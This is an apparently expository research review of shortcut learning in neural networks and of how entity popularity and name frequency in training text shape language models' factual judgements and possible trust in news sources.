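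Their experiment with coloured digits had a more dramatic result but is less relevant to this question. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In training, colour matched the label 90% of the time in one half of the data and 80% in the other, but in the test it matched only 10% of the time. A standard network scored 23.7% on the test, while one trained with a penalty on large outputs, designed to reduce starvation, scored 68.4%.

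However, the researchers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits, so a digit's shape could predict at most 75% of the labels. Colour was therefore the better predictor in the training data, and any method that maximised training accuracy would have used it. Pezeshki and colleagues also caution that they used the test data to choose each method's settings.

### Predictivity and availability

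In the two-cue task, the network relies on s because it is larger, even though it is less accurate. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate these two properties in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. A cue's *predictivity* is how often it indicates the right label, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They object that "strength" in the theory of gradient starvation mixes the two.

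Hermann and colleagues generated data from two hidden values, a core cue and a shortcut cue, so that they could vary how predictive a cue was separately from how available it was. The core cue was right 90% of the time, and the shortcut cue was right at most that often. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by up to 64 relative to the core cue. In other experiments, they made the core cue harder to recover by passing it through layers of a random network.

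Because the cues were correlated and neither was perfect, even an ideal classifier would have used both to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier did. The networks relied more on the more available cue when both were equally predictive, and if the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear models.

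According to one theorem, a very wide network with one hidden layer is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 if a₁μ₁ is greater than a₂μ₂, where a is a cue's availability and μ rises with its predictivity. The value of μ is 1.28 for a cue that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive cue once that cue is about 1.24 times as available. The theorem relies on several approximations and shows which cue the network favors, but not by how much.

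Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs of water birds and land birds. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time, but networks relied on the background more than an ideal classifier would. Making the background smaller or removing its colour improved accuracy on pictures where the bird and background did not match.

Predictivity and availability are harder to separate outside such experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures the availability of a shortcut in trained networks and finds that it rises with the shortcut's correlation with the correct label. A measurement of how easily a language model uses fame could therefore, taken alone, partly reflect how well fame predicted something in the training text.

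### The loss function

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that the logistic loss itself causes shortcut learning. Their experiment shows that a small change to the two-cue task can make a temporary shortcut permanent. They gave s a size of 10 and added 298 random numbers, unrelated to the answer, to each example. They trained a logistic regression on 1,000 examples, then tested it on data where s agreed with y only 10% of the time.

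After 50,000 passes through the training data, the model got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples. Its training loss was around a billionth, so training had not stopped too early. The model got the exceptions right by memorising their random numbers instead of switching to r.

The model can memorise exceptions because each example has its own random numbers. Setting its 298 noise weights to match one exception's numbers adds about 298 to that exception's margin. On any other example, the products of the weights and the numbers mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 17 in either direction. The model can therefore correct the exceptions with little harm to its other answers.

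The preference for small weights favors s. To produce a margin of 1 by itself, r needs a weight of 1, but s needs only 0.1 because its size is 10. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution relies more on s than on r if the exceptions are few, s is large enough, and there are enough random numbers for each exception. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, as it did here.

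As an alternative, they propose losses that push every example towards the same margin. In this task, only r can give all examples the same margin, so s loses its advantage. On two sets of photographs and one of online comments, these losses also improved accuracy for the group of examples on which the model did worst.

Such improvements do not prove that the loss was the original cause. One of the successful methods was a penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues had derived from a different theory in their paper on gradient starvation, so its success fits both explanations.

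### Where the accounts disagree

Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only early training and does not explain why a network fails to learn the better cue later. Simplicity bias also cannot explain their result, since r and s are equally simple. They add that their task violates an assumption in the theory of gradient starvation. These objections show that neither account covers every shortcut, but both effects could still occur in the same network. The high training scores in Shah and colleagues' strictest test suggest that their networks combined a simple cue with memorised exceptions.

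Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models, whereas Puli and colleagues found a strong and lasting one. The difference in the data probably explains this. Hermann and colleagues used inputs that contained only the two cues, so a model had no irrelevant numbers it could use to memorise exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues also found that a max-margin classifier ignores the misleading cue when the inputs contain only the two cues, but relies on it when the intended signal is a detailed representation of a handwritten digit.

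Researchers also dispute whether training causes simplicity bias at all. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks with random weights already favoured simple functions. On that view, the bias comes from how a network's parameters determine its behaviour, and a different training method would not remove it.

Despite these disputes, exceptions, the examples in which the easy cue gives the wrong answer, are important in most of the results. Without any exceptions, training does little to push the network towards the better cue. If there are only a few, the network may memorise them, but a larger number pushes it more strongly towards the better cue.

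### Theory from 2026

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses the role of exceptions to a shortcut in a network with one hidden layer. The right answer depends on whether two input values differ, which no single weighted sum can detect. A third input value is an easy cue that matches the answer in all but a share λ of the examples.

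The network learns the easy cue first and exponentially fast. As its margins grow, they suppress learning of the intended signal. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that when the cue and the signal conflict in extremely few training examples, the network ends up right on almost all cases where the two agree and wrong on almost all cases where they conflict. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the signal if the easy cue were absent.

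When exceptions were common enough, simulated networks later learned the signal but also kept the easy cue, with separate groups of units responding to each. In a simplified version with a single unit, the signal grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of examples that are exceptions. This rate is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and about four times lower, 0.09, when 1% are.

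*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes how the shrinking effect of easy examples can also help. Once a network gets these examples right, the remaining exceptions account for a larger share of each training step. According to the paper, this can be enough to overcome simplicity bias in capable models. The two-cue task shows the same shift, with the conflict cases accounting for 10% of the growth in r's weight at the first step and about half at step 30.

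Most of this theory concerns networks much simpler than *transformers*, the networks behind today's language models. Transformers use *attention*, which determines how strongly each earlier piece of text affects the next prediction. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) notes that researchers understand much less about how attention develops. It proves that one natural simplification, training attention for a single step and then training the output layer, cannot learn the artificial language it studies.

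*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) is more relevant to the question of names. It derives which associations between tokens (words or parts of words) emerge in the first steps of training. One term in the result measures how similar two tokens are by comparing the tokens that come before them. This term weights each preceding token by the square of its frequency, so a token that is ten times as common counts a hundred times as much.

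If this carries over to news sites, common phrases such as "according to" would at first influence how a model groups the sites' names far more than rare words such as "discredited" would. But this is only one term in a description of early training, and a large language model trains for a very long time afterwards.

### Popularity and reliability in pretraining

None of these theorems covers the pretraining of a full language model or the names of sources, so applying them to popularity is an inference. It starts from the fact that some information about a source is much easier to extract from text than the rest.

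Wherever a sentence could continue with the name of a news site, a model lowers its loss by giving common names a higher probability. Each occurrence of a name therefore gives the model information about how common the name is, which it can use without any other knowledge. To learn how accurate a site is, the model has to connect the site's reports with corrections and criticism that often appear in other documents, and few next-word predictions depend on knowing this.

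Suppose a site's name occurs a million times in the training data, and 500 of those occurrences are in passages that discuss the site's errors. All million occurrences help the model learn how common the name is, but only those 500 provide direct evidence about the site's accuracy. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, frequency is much more available than reliability.

This does not yet explain why a model would trust famous sources. In the two-cue task, both cues predict an answer y, but pretraining text has no general label for trustworthiness. Training would need a substitute, such as passages in which writers accept or reject a claim because of its source. Fine-tuning could also provide one if human raters prefer answers that agree with well-known outlets. If fame predicts acceptance in such data, a model could learn to rely on fame before it learns to use reliability. This is the weakest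 part of the argument because the theory does not establish whether training text contains such a pattern.

Reliability may also be easier to learn than the argument assumes, because writers often put a site's reputation right next to its name, as in "the satirical website" or "the discredited tabloid". People also write more about the accuracy of famous sources, so a model may give obscure sources less weight only because its training data contains less information about them.

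The experiments by Puli and colleagues suggest another possibility, that a model relies on fame in general and memorises the most notorious exceptions. It would then rate a well-known hoax site correctly but wrongly rate as trustworthy a popular site whose poor record fewer people have written about. A test using only notorious outlets would miss this shortcut.

Researchers could test the claim about ease of learning with copies of a language model saved at different stages of pretraining. The claim would be wrong if the copies could rank equally famous sources by reliability as early as they could rank sources by frequency. A stricter test would train models on text about invented outlets, varying accuracy and frequency independently and including some passages that show accurate outlets deserve more trust. If the inference is right, trust judgements will follow frequency first, and this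 stage will last longer when famous but inaccurate outlets are rare. The inference would be wrong if the judgements followed accuracy from the start, even when the two cues conflicted.

Studying finished models can provide only part of the answer, because a model may stop using a shortcut during training. Suppose researchers have checked how often the names of famous and obscure sources occur in a model's training text, and the model gives equal weight to sources it knows to be equally reliable. It does not use popularity as a shortcut for those sources, but it may have done so earlier in training, just as the two-cue model relied on the easier cue for almost 100 steps.

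## Famous entities in factual answers: training-text counts and controlled comparisons

Most companies keep the training text of their language models private, so outsiders cannot count how often a name occurs in it. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models, which lets researchers compare how often a name occurs with the models' answers. Studies of other models usually have to use page views instead, but one of them separates the influence of fame from that of knowledge. This research is mostly about rivers, cities, people and similar subjects, because facts about them are easier to check than the reliability of a news site.

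### Counting names in 7.4 trillion tokens

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, searched the 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo training text for the names of people, places, organisations, works of art and products. They drew 5,000 entities of each type at random from Wikidata, a public database, and used another language model to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States. They then counted how often each entity's name and remaining aliases occurred, and kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most common entities of each type, 2,000 in all.

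The study measured popularity using Wikipedia page views from July 2015 to December 2024 and the judgments of two OLMo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models either rated each entity from 0 to 1,000 or chose the more popular of two, and a statistical method turned the pairwise choices into a ranking.

The table gives each measure's rank correlation with exposure, averaged over the five types of entity.

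| Measure | All entities | Rarest 200 of each type | Most common 200 of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Ratings, 7B model | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| Choices, 7B model | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| Ratings, 32B model | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Choices, 32B model | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The figures for all entities look high partly because Mozafari and colleagues left out the middle 4,600 entities of each type. A measure that separated the 200 common entities from the 200 rare ones but ordered each group at random would have an expected correlation with exposure of 0.75. (The ranks of n entities have a variance of about n²/12, and the difference between the two groups accounts for n²/16, or three quarters of it.) Page views have a correlation of 0.755, about the same as this crude measure.

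The correlations within each group better show how well a measure orders the entities. Among the rare entities, the correlation was only 0.308 even for the larger model's choices. Mozafari and colleagues kept only the extremes because comparing all 5,000 entities of each type in pairs would have taken about 750 million prompts.

### The missing correlation

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow page views. This conclusion needs the correlation between the judgements and page views, which their results do not include. They instead compare two correlations with exposure, 0.795 for the larger model's choices and 0.755 for page views. Exposure therefore correlates slightly more strongly with the larger model's choices than with page views, but this does not establish that the choices follow exposure more closely than page views.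 For the smaller model, exposure correlates more strongly with page views than with the model's choices.

The missing correlation could be anywhere from about 0.20 to just under 1. If two rankings have correlations a and b with a third, their correlation with each other must lie within √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) of ab. Here a and b are 0.795 and 0.755, and the range is approximate because both are averages. The larger model's choices could match page views much less closely than exposure, or much more closely. Mozafari and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could calculate the missing correlation.

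Even if the conclusion is right, it does not describe a shortcut, because the prompts asked about popularity. The results show that the models can produce information about fame when asked, which fits the theoretical argument that the frequency of a name is easy to learn. They don't show that fame affects answers to questions about other things.

The results for organisations are the most relevant to news sites. Among the 200 most common organisations, exposure had a correlation of only 0.280 with page views, compared with 0.427 with the larger model's choices. If news sites are similar, page views are only a rough measure of how often the names of well-known outlets appeared in a model's training text.

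### Accuracy on rare and common entities

Exposure also affects whether a model can answer questions about an entity. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. On a set of trivia questions, the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM improved from 25% accuracy to above 55% as the number of such documents increased from 10 to 10,000.

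Questions about rare facts could be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also tested for a causal effect. They trained one model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages and another on the same collection without the documents relevant to certain questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. Both models did poorly on questions that had few documents to begin with. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain some of its loss in accuracy. Rare facts did not seem harder for people, who were most accurate, on another set of questions, on those with the fewest relevant documents.

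The subject's fame alone did not explain accuracy. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer correlated with the number of documents that mentioned the subject. A name can therefore appear often in a model's training text without the model learning a particular fact about it.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) presents 14,000 questions about entities with very different numbers of Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, a version of GPT-3 was right 19% of the time, and a much smaller model with 6 billion parameters was right 15%. Larger models had a clear advantage only on questions about popular entities.

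Newer models have far more information about rare entities but often fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To count as recalling the fact without the passage, the model had to answer each of four differently worded questions correctly in more than half of its gradable attempts.

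By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. The difference in recall was much larger. Without writing out any reasoning first, the model recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least viewed. Reasoning raised recall by 11.3 points for the popular facts and 20.1 points for the rare ones.

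These percentages may be too high for rare entities in general, because every entity in the test had a Wikipedia page. The passages may also have helped some models guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. Still, the results suggest another reason a model might give an obscure news site little weight. It may have learned that the site is accurate but fail to recall this when it answers.

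A model's statements aren't always more accurate when the entity is more popular. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked three models for everything they knew about 600 entities and checked samples of the answers against Wikipedia and other web pages. They sorted the entities into three popularity groups by the number of Wikidata statements about each. GPT-5.4 covered 34% of the facts in the references for the least popular group and 47% for the most popular, but the share of its statements that the references supported fell from 69% to 62%. Coverage and support both rose for DeepSeek V3.2. Llama 4 Scout covered about 9% of the facts in every group.

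The prompt may have caused part of this pattern. It included a note that there might be 50 to 100 or more facts about very popular subjects but only 5 or 10 about less popular ones. In a separate experiment by Giordano and Razniewski, raising these numbers increased GPT-5.4's coverage and reduced the share of supported statements, much as popularity did.

A model may get many questions about obscure entities wrong because it never learned the facts or fails to recall them. To test whether fame misleads a model, researchers need questions that the model has the information to answer and on which the famous option is sometimes wrong.

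### Which river is longer?

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, met these conditions with questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" They tested ten openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families. The questions covered ten numerical attributes:

- the length of rivers, the elevation of mountains and the height of buildings
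- the population of cities and of countries
- the capacity of stadiums and the number of students at universities
- the social media followers of well-known people
- the atomic number of chemical elements
- the heat of chilli peppers

For most attributes, Lehmann and colleagues took about 1,000 of the most popular entities in Wikidata. They paired each one with a random entity from the lower half of the ranking for that attribute and another from the upper half, to include both close and easy comparisons. They asked about each pair in 12 ways, using both orders of the names and six wordings, three for the larger item and three for the smaller.

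Separately, they asked each model for the numbers themselves, such as the length of the Danube in kilometres. They worded each question three ways and kept the answer the model gave the highest probability. For each pair, they could then check whether the model's choice was correct, whether its own numbers put the two items in the right order, and whether the choice agreed with those numbers.

The models' numbers were in the right order much more often than their choices were correct. The smallest models chose correctly only slightly more often than chance. Larger models made better choices, but not always because their numbers were more accurate. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had more accurate numbers than some much larger models but made worse choices.

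The scoring gave the numerical answers a small advantage over the choices. When a reply contained several possible numbers, the software kept the one closest to the truth. Lehmann and colleagues did this because models sometimes mentioned a year or gave a value in two units, but it could also have improved the scores of some wrong answers. Since the prompts asked for short answers, the advantage probably explains little of the difference.

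### A balanced set of questions

Usually naming the more famous item may be reasonable, because fame and size often go together. Mount Everest, for example, is famous for being the highest mountain. In the questions, the more famous item was the larger one in 68% of pairs for countries, 65% for stadiums, 63% for cities, 61% for rivers and 50% for buildings. The figure was only 24% for chemical elements, because well-known elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen have low atomic numbers.

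To separate fame from other influences, Lehmann and colleagues described every question by four yes-or-no properties:

- **Popularity:** is the larger item also the more famous one, as measured by page views?
- **Order:** does the larger item come first in the question?
- **Co-occurrence:** is the larger item's name more closely associated with words such as "longest" or "tallest"?
- **Own knowledge:** do the model's own numbers put the two items in the right order?

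The researchers measured co-occurrence with an existing set of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. This cue can mislead, for example by suggesting that the Red Fort in Delhi (33 metres) is taller than the Colonius tower in Cologne (266 metres).

Four yes-or-no properties have 16 possible combinations. For each model, attribute and wording, Lehmann and colleagues found the combination with the fewest questions and randomly drew that number from each of the others. In the resulting set, the more famous item is the larger one in exactly half of the questions, regardless of the order of the names, their associations or the accuracy of the model's numbers. Always choosing the more famous item would therefore score 50%, the same as guessing.

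This makes the set a cue-conflict test with three controls, but excludes most of the questions. For Qwen3-32B, 4,800 of 22,872 questions about cities remained, or about 50 for each combination and wording. Only 90 of 4,704 questions about countries remained, or about one for each. The rarest combinations were probably those in which the model was wrong about a country's population. The balanced set therefore overrepresents questions about facts that a model has wrong, so it can't show how often fame causes errors in ordinary use.

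### The risk ratio

Lehmann and colleagues measured each property's influence with a *risk ratio*, the model's accuracy when the property holds divided by its accuracy when it does not. Suppose a model is right 66% of the time when the larger item is the more famous one and 55% of the time when it is not. The risk ratio for popularity is then 0.66 / 0.55 = 1.2. If fame made no difference, the ratio would be 1.

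The same example shows how often the model picks the more famous item as the larger one. It does so in 66% of questions where the more famous item is larger, by answering correctly, and in 45% of questions where it is smaller, by answering incorrectly. The two kinds of question are equally common, so the model picks the more famous item 55.5% of the time overall. If fame had no effect on its answers, the figure would be 50%, so a ratio of 1.2 is a fairly small bias.

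| Property | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Popularity | about 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Order | the largest effect among the three surface cues in every model, almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B |
| Co-occurrence | typically about 1.05 to 1.15 |
| Own knowledge | rises with model size, to about 1.5 in the largest models |

Popularity had a consistent effect across model sizes, but it was much weaker than the effect of name order. In most of the small and medium-sized models, order also mattered more than the model's own numbers. If a study of sources always names the famous site first, researchers could easily mistake the effect of order for that of fame.

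Lehmann and colleagues warn that other differences between the questions could explain part of the effect of popularity. An obvious candidate is the gap in size between the two items, which the balanced set does not control for. Fame and size usually rise together, so the gap is probably wider when the more famous item is also the larger one, and a wider gap makes the question easier. Lehmann and colleagues calculated how strongly a hidden factor would have to be associated with both the cue and correct answers to explain each result. Risk ratios of about 1.1 to 1.6 would be enough for popularity and co-occurrence, while the effect of order in Qwen3-1.7B would require 3.28.

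Risk ratios are also hard to compare between models. If a cue raises accuracy by 10 points, the ratio is 1.2 for a model that starts at 50% but only 1.125 for one that starts at 80%. Similar ratios in a small and a large model therefore don't mean that fame changes the same number of answers. The paper concludes from the rising ratio for own knowledge that larger models rely more on what they know. The ratios are weak evidence for this, but the paper has better evidence that doesn't depend on comparing them.

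### What changes with model size

Lehmann and colleagues fitted a simple formula to each model's choices. It used only the relative popularity of the two items, their association with words such as "longest", and any general preference for the first or second name. On average, it predicted between 59% and 70% of a model's choices. For the smallest models, it predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. Popularity does not explain all of the formula's accuracy, because the formula could also benefit from the strong effect of order.

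When the formula and the model's numbers supported different items, small models such as Llama3-1B more often chose the item the formula predicted. Larger models more often chose the item their numbers supported, and these choices were mostly correct. Few choices matched neither the formula nor the numbers, although the smallest Llama model had a notable share of them.

Lehmann and colleagues then compared the questions on which a model followed its numbers with those on which it followed the surface cues. In the largest models, the gap between the model's two numbers was on average 0.79 standard deviations wider when the model followed them. In the smallest models, the difference was only 0.04. The large models also tended to follow surface cues when their numbers were inaccurate or changed with the wording of the question.

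So the larger models used their numbers mainly when the numbers were likely to give the right order. This would explain why they made better choices than some smaller models whose numbers were more accurate. But the analysis is only correlational, so it doesn't prove that a model's uncertainty caused it to rely on fame.

### When following fame is reasonable

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that relying on surface cues may be rational when a model's knowledge is noisy. A calculation with the city questions shows when this is true for fame. The more famous city is the larger one in 63% of the pairs. Suppose the model's own numbers give the right order for 55% of a group of difficult pairs, and that the errors of the two cues are unrelated.

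The numbers are right and fame is wrong in 0.55 × 0.37 ≈ 20% of these pairs, while fame is right and the numbers are wrong in 0.45 × 0.63 ≈ 28%. Fame is therefore right in 58% of the pairs where they give different answers, so the model should follow fame in those pairs. If the numbers were right for 90% of all pairs, they would be right in 84% of the pairs where the answers differ, and the model should follow them instead. The better choice switches from fame to the numbers once the numbers are right for more than 63% of all pairs, which is fame's accuracy.

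This argument depends on how well fame predicts the answer to the particular question. If a model applied the same rule to chemical elements, it would be wrong for about three quarters of the pairs. The argument does not apply to the order of the names, because Lehmann and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders, so the order contained no information about the answer.

In the balanced set, the more famous option is correct only half of the time, so a model that sensibly relies on fame for difficult questions about cities gets no benefit there. A risk ratio above 1 is therefore evidence that fame influences the model's choices, but not that this influence lowers its accuracy on ordinary questions.

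The behavior of Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B is harder to justify, since they often followed surface cues even though their own numbers would have given better answers. But a model that must answer immediately has to recall both numbers and compare them without writing either down, and Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall even a single stored fact under such conditions. Some of the apparent preference for fame could therefore be a fallback when recall fails.

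Guessing that the more famous city is the larger one can be rational and still be a shortcut, since it fails when the smaller city is more famous. But removing this heuristic could make the model less accurate, unless the model also gets better at using its own knowledge.

### The effect of step-by-step reasoning

If models rely on fame because they cannot recall and compare two numbers at once, writing out the steps should help. Lehmann and colleagues tested this with the three Qwen3 models, which can reason in writing before they answer, allowing up to 1,024 tokens for the reasoning and answer together. Average accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and agreement between the models' choices and the numbers they gave separately rose by nearly as much.

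On the balanced questions, reasoning made the effects of popularity, order and co-occurrence negligible in the models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. In the model with 1.7 billion parameters, reasoning hardly changed the effects of popularity and co-occurrence. It weakened the effect of order, but order was still decisive.

The written reasoning did not always show how the models reached their answers. In a sample that Lehmann and colleagues read, the models often seemed to choose an answer and then produce numbers to support it. Sometimes they skipped the reasoning, used a heuristic argument or ran out of tokens.

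Reasoning could also change the numbers themselves. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B gave heights of 2,160 metres for Mount Davis in the United States and 1,686 metres for Grand Colombier in France, which put the two in the wrong order. The correct heights are 979 and 1,534 metres. When it reasoned about which mountain was lower, the model gave about 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly chose Mount Davis. In this case, reasoning improved both heights, and the model based its comparison on them. Lehmann and colleagues believe reasoning mainly changes which information a model follows, but they did not measure how often it also improves the numbers.

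Many current chatbots reason before they answer, so these results make it risky to assume that the effects found in direct answers apply to them. The results don't rule out an effect of fame in such systems, because the experiment covered only one family of models and only questions with a clear numerical answer. A model can write down two river lengths and compare them, but it has no equally standard number for the reliability of a news site.

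### Combining counts with controlled comparisons

Counts can link a model's behaviour to its training text, but a correlation does not establish the cause. The retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues is the best causal evidence, but it concerns the accuracy of answers, not a preference for famous names. The balanced comparisons by Lehmann and colleagues show that fame can influence answers to questions that are not about fame. Because they measured fame by page views, they cannot tell whether this influence comes from how often a name occurs in the training text or from what the text says about it.

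A single study could combine the two methods by repeating the balanced comparisons with the OLMo models, using counts from their training text instead of page views. The most informative pairs would be those where one item has more page views but the other appears more often in the training text. If exposure in training drives the effect, the models should tend to treat the item that appears more often as the larger one, even when their own numbers are equally accurate for both kinds of pair.

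The method could also be adapted to study trust in sources. Instead of asking a model for numbers about rivers and cities, researchers would ask it to rate the reliability of news sites. They would then have it choose between pairs of sites, presenting each pair in both orders, and test whether its choices follow its own ratings or the sites' fame.

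## When popularity is fair evidence of reliability, and when relying on it is a shortcut

Popularity alone can be some evidence that a news site is reliable. Suppose 60% of popular sites and 30% of obscure ones are reliable, and there are equally many of each. A randomly chosen site then has a 45% chance of being reliable. Learning that it is popular raises the chance to 60%, and learning that it is obscure lowers it to 30%.

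The same reasoning can justify belief updates of different sizes. Suppose a language model's first answer is 40 and an outlet puts the figure at 80. For simplicity, assume that reliable outlets are always right and unreliable ones provide no information. If a popular outlet has a 60% chance of being reliable and an obscure one has a 30% chance, the model should settle on 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64 when the outlet is popular and 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52 when it is obscure. The update is twice as large for the popular outlet (24 compared with 12), although the model has made no error.

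### What an accuracy record changes

Popularity matters here only because the model doesn't know the outlet's record. The odds that an outlet is reliable start at 60 to 40 for a popular outlet and 30 to 70 for an obscure one. Suppose reliable outlets get 95% of their reports right and unreliable ones 55%. Each correct report then multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.55 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one by 0.05 / 0.45 ≈ 0.11.

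| Checked reports | Chance that a popular outlet is reliable | Chance that an obscure outlet is reliable | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| 4 of 5 correct | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| 5 of 5 correct | 96% | 87% | 9 |
| 10 of 10 correct | 99.7% | 99.0% | 0.7 |
| 19 of 20 correct | 99.98% | 99.94% | less than 0.1 |

Getting four out of five reports right is almost no evidence of whether an outlet is reliable, because reliable and unreliable outlets are about equally likely to have that record. Popularity can therefore matter as much after a short record as it did with no record, but after 20 reports it makes almost no difference.

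The calculation assumes that reliable outlets are equally accurate whether or not they are famous. If large newsrooms were better at checking foreign statistics, for example, popularity would still add a little evidence of accuracy on that subject. But anyone who knows an outlet's record on the relevant subject should give its fame little or no weight.

### Popularity and reliability among real news sites

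The percentages in this example are invented. To find the real relationship, researchers need reliability ratings for many sites. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) provide ratings for 11,520 web domains in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. They started with six sets of expert ratings, the smallest covering only 60 domains. They estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones, then combined the sets using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of several measures that captures as much of their variation as possible.

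That sum accounted for 68% of the variation, and Ashkinaze and colleagues used it as their reliability score. Reuters scored 1.00, the New York Times 0.86, Fox News 0.53, Breitbart 0.30 and Natural News 0.00.

Lin and colleagues do not report how these scores correlate with popularity. When they gave more weight to sites with a high Open PageRank score, the raters agreed with each other about as well as before. This suggests that experts agree about prominent sites, but not that prominent sites are more reliable.

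*Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking* (Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues, 2020) compared news sites' traffic from 6,890 Americans with the sites' reliability scores from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The correlation between a site's score and the logarithm of its number of visitors was 0.03. For the logarithm of page views, it was 0.05, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. For visitor numbers, the correlation was 0.09 among sites with mostly Democratic audiences and −0.12 among those with mostly Republican audiences, although the negative figure could be due to chance.

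Noise in the data probably doesn't explain these low figures, because the same data contained a much better cue. Sites whose visitors had more varied political views tended to have higher scores, with a correlation of 0.38 after the researchers allowed for the visitors' average political position.

By comparison, the invented percentages imply a correlation of about 0.30. For two equally large groups, the correlation is half the difference between their shares of reliable outlets, divided by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the overall share. Here that is 0.15 / √(0.45 × 0.55). If the correlation were 0.03, about 46.5% of popular outlets and 43.5% of obscure ones would be reliable, and the justified updates in the earlier example would be 18.6 and 17.4 instead of 24 and 12. This conversion is rough, since Bhadani and colleagues did not divide sites into two groups, but it suggests that a large audience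 alone justifies very little extra trust.

The relationship could be stronger elsewhere. The study covers only American visitors and sites that NewsGuard had rated, so it may miss many sites that hardly anyone visits. More importantly, language models learn from text rather than browsing records. If writers mostly cite outlets they have good reason to trust, how often an outlet appears in training text could predict its reliability better than visitor numbers do. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, which cover 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries, would let researchers repeat the comparison outside the United States. Ideally, they would also count the outlets' names in training text, as Mozafari and colleagues did for other names.

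### The recognition heuristic

People also use fame to judge things they know little about. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, describe the *recognition heuristic*. A person who recognises only one of two objects infers that it has the higher value on whatever is in question. In a small informal test, they asked Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego. All of the Germans did, although about half did not recognise San Antonio.

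The rule works well if it has a high *recognition validity*, the share of such pairs in which the recognised object has the higher value. Suppose someone recognises 50 of 100 cities, the recognition validity is 0.8, and the person can pick the larger of two recognised cities 60% of the time. The person recognises exactly one city in 50.5% of all pairs, neither in 24.7%, and both in 24.7%. If they guess when they recognise neither, they are right in 0.505 × 0.8 + 0.247 × 0.5 + 0.247 × 0.6 ≈ 68% of pairs. Someone who recognises all 100 cities but knows no more about them is right in only 60%.

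Recognising a city is evidence that it is large, because newspapers write more about large cities. Across the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the number of *Chicago Tribune* articles mentioning a city had a correlation of 0.70 with its population and 0.79 with the share of surveyed Chicago residents who recognised it. Recognition had a correlation of 0.60 with population. For a language model, training text takes the place of the newspaper. Judging by the figures for website visitors, the correlation between an outlet's reliability and how often text mentions it may be far weaker than 0.70.

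People can keep relying on recognition when they have other information. Goldstein and Gigerenzer taught 21 students that German cities with a team in the top football league tend to be large, and that certain well-known cities had no such team. When the students compared one of these cities with a city they did not recognise, they still judged the familiar one larger in 273 of 296 cases. This may have been reasonable, because recognition is a good cue to population, and the lack of a team favoured the unfamiliar city only if the students gave recognition no weight.

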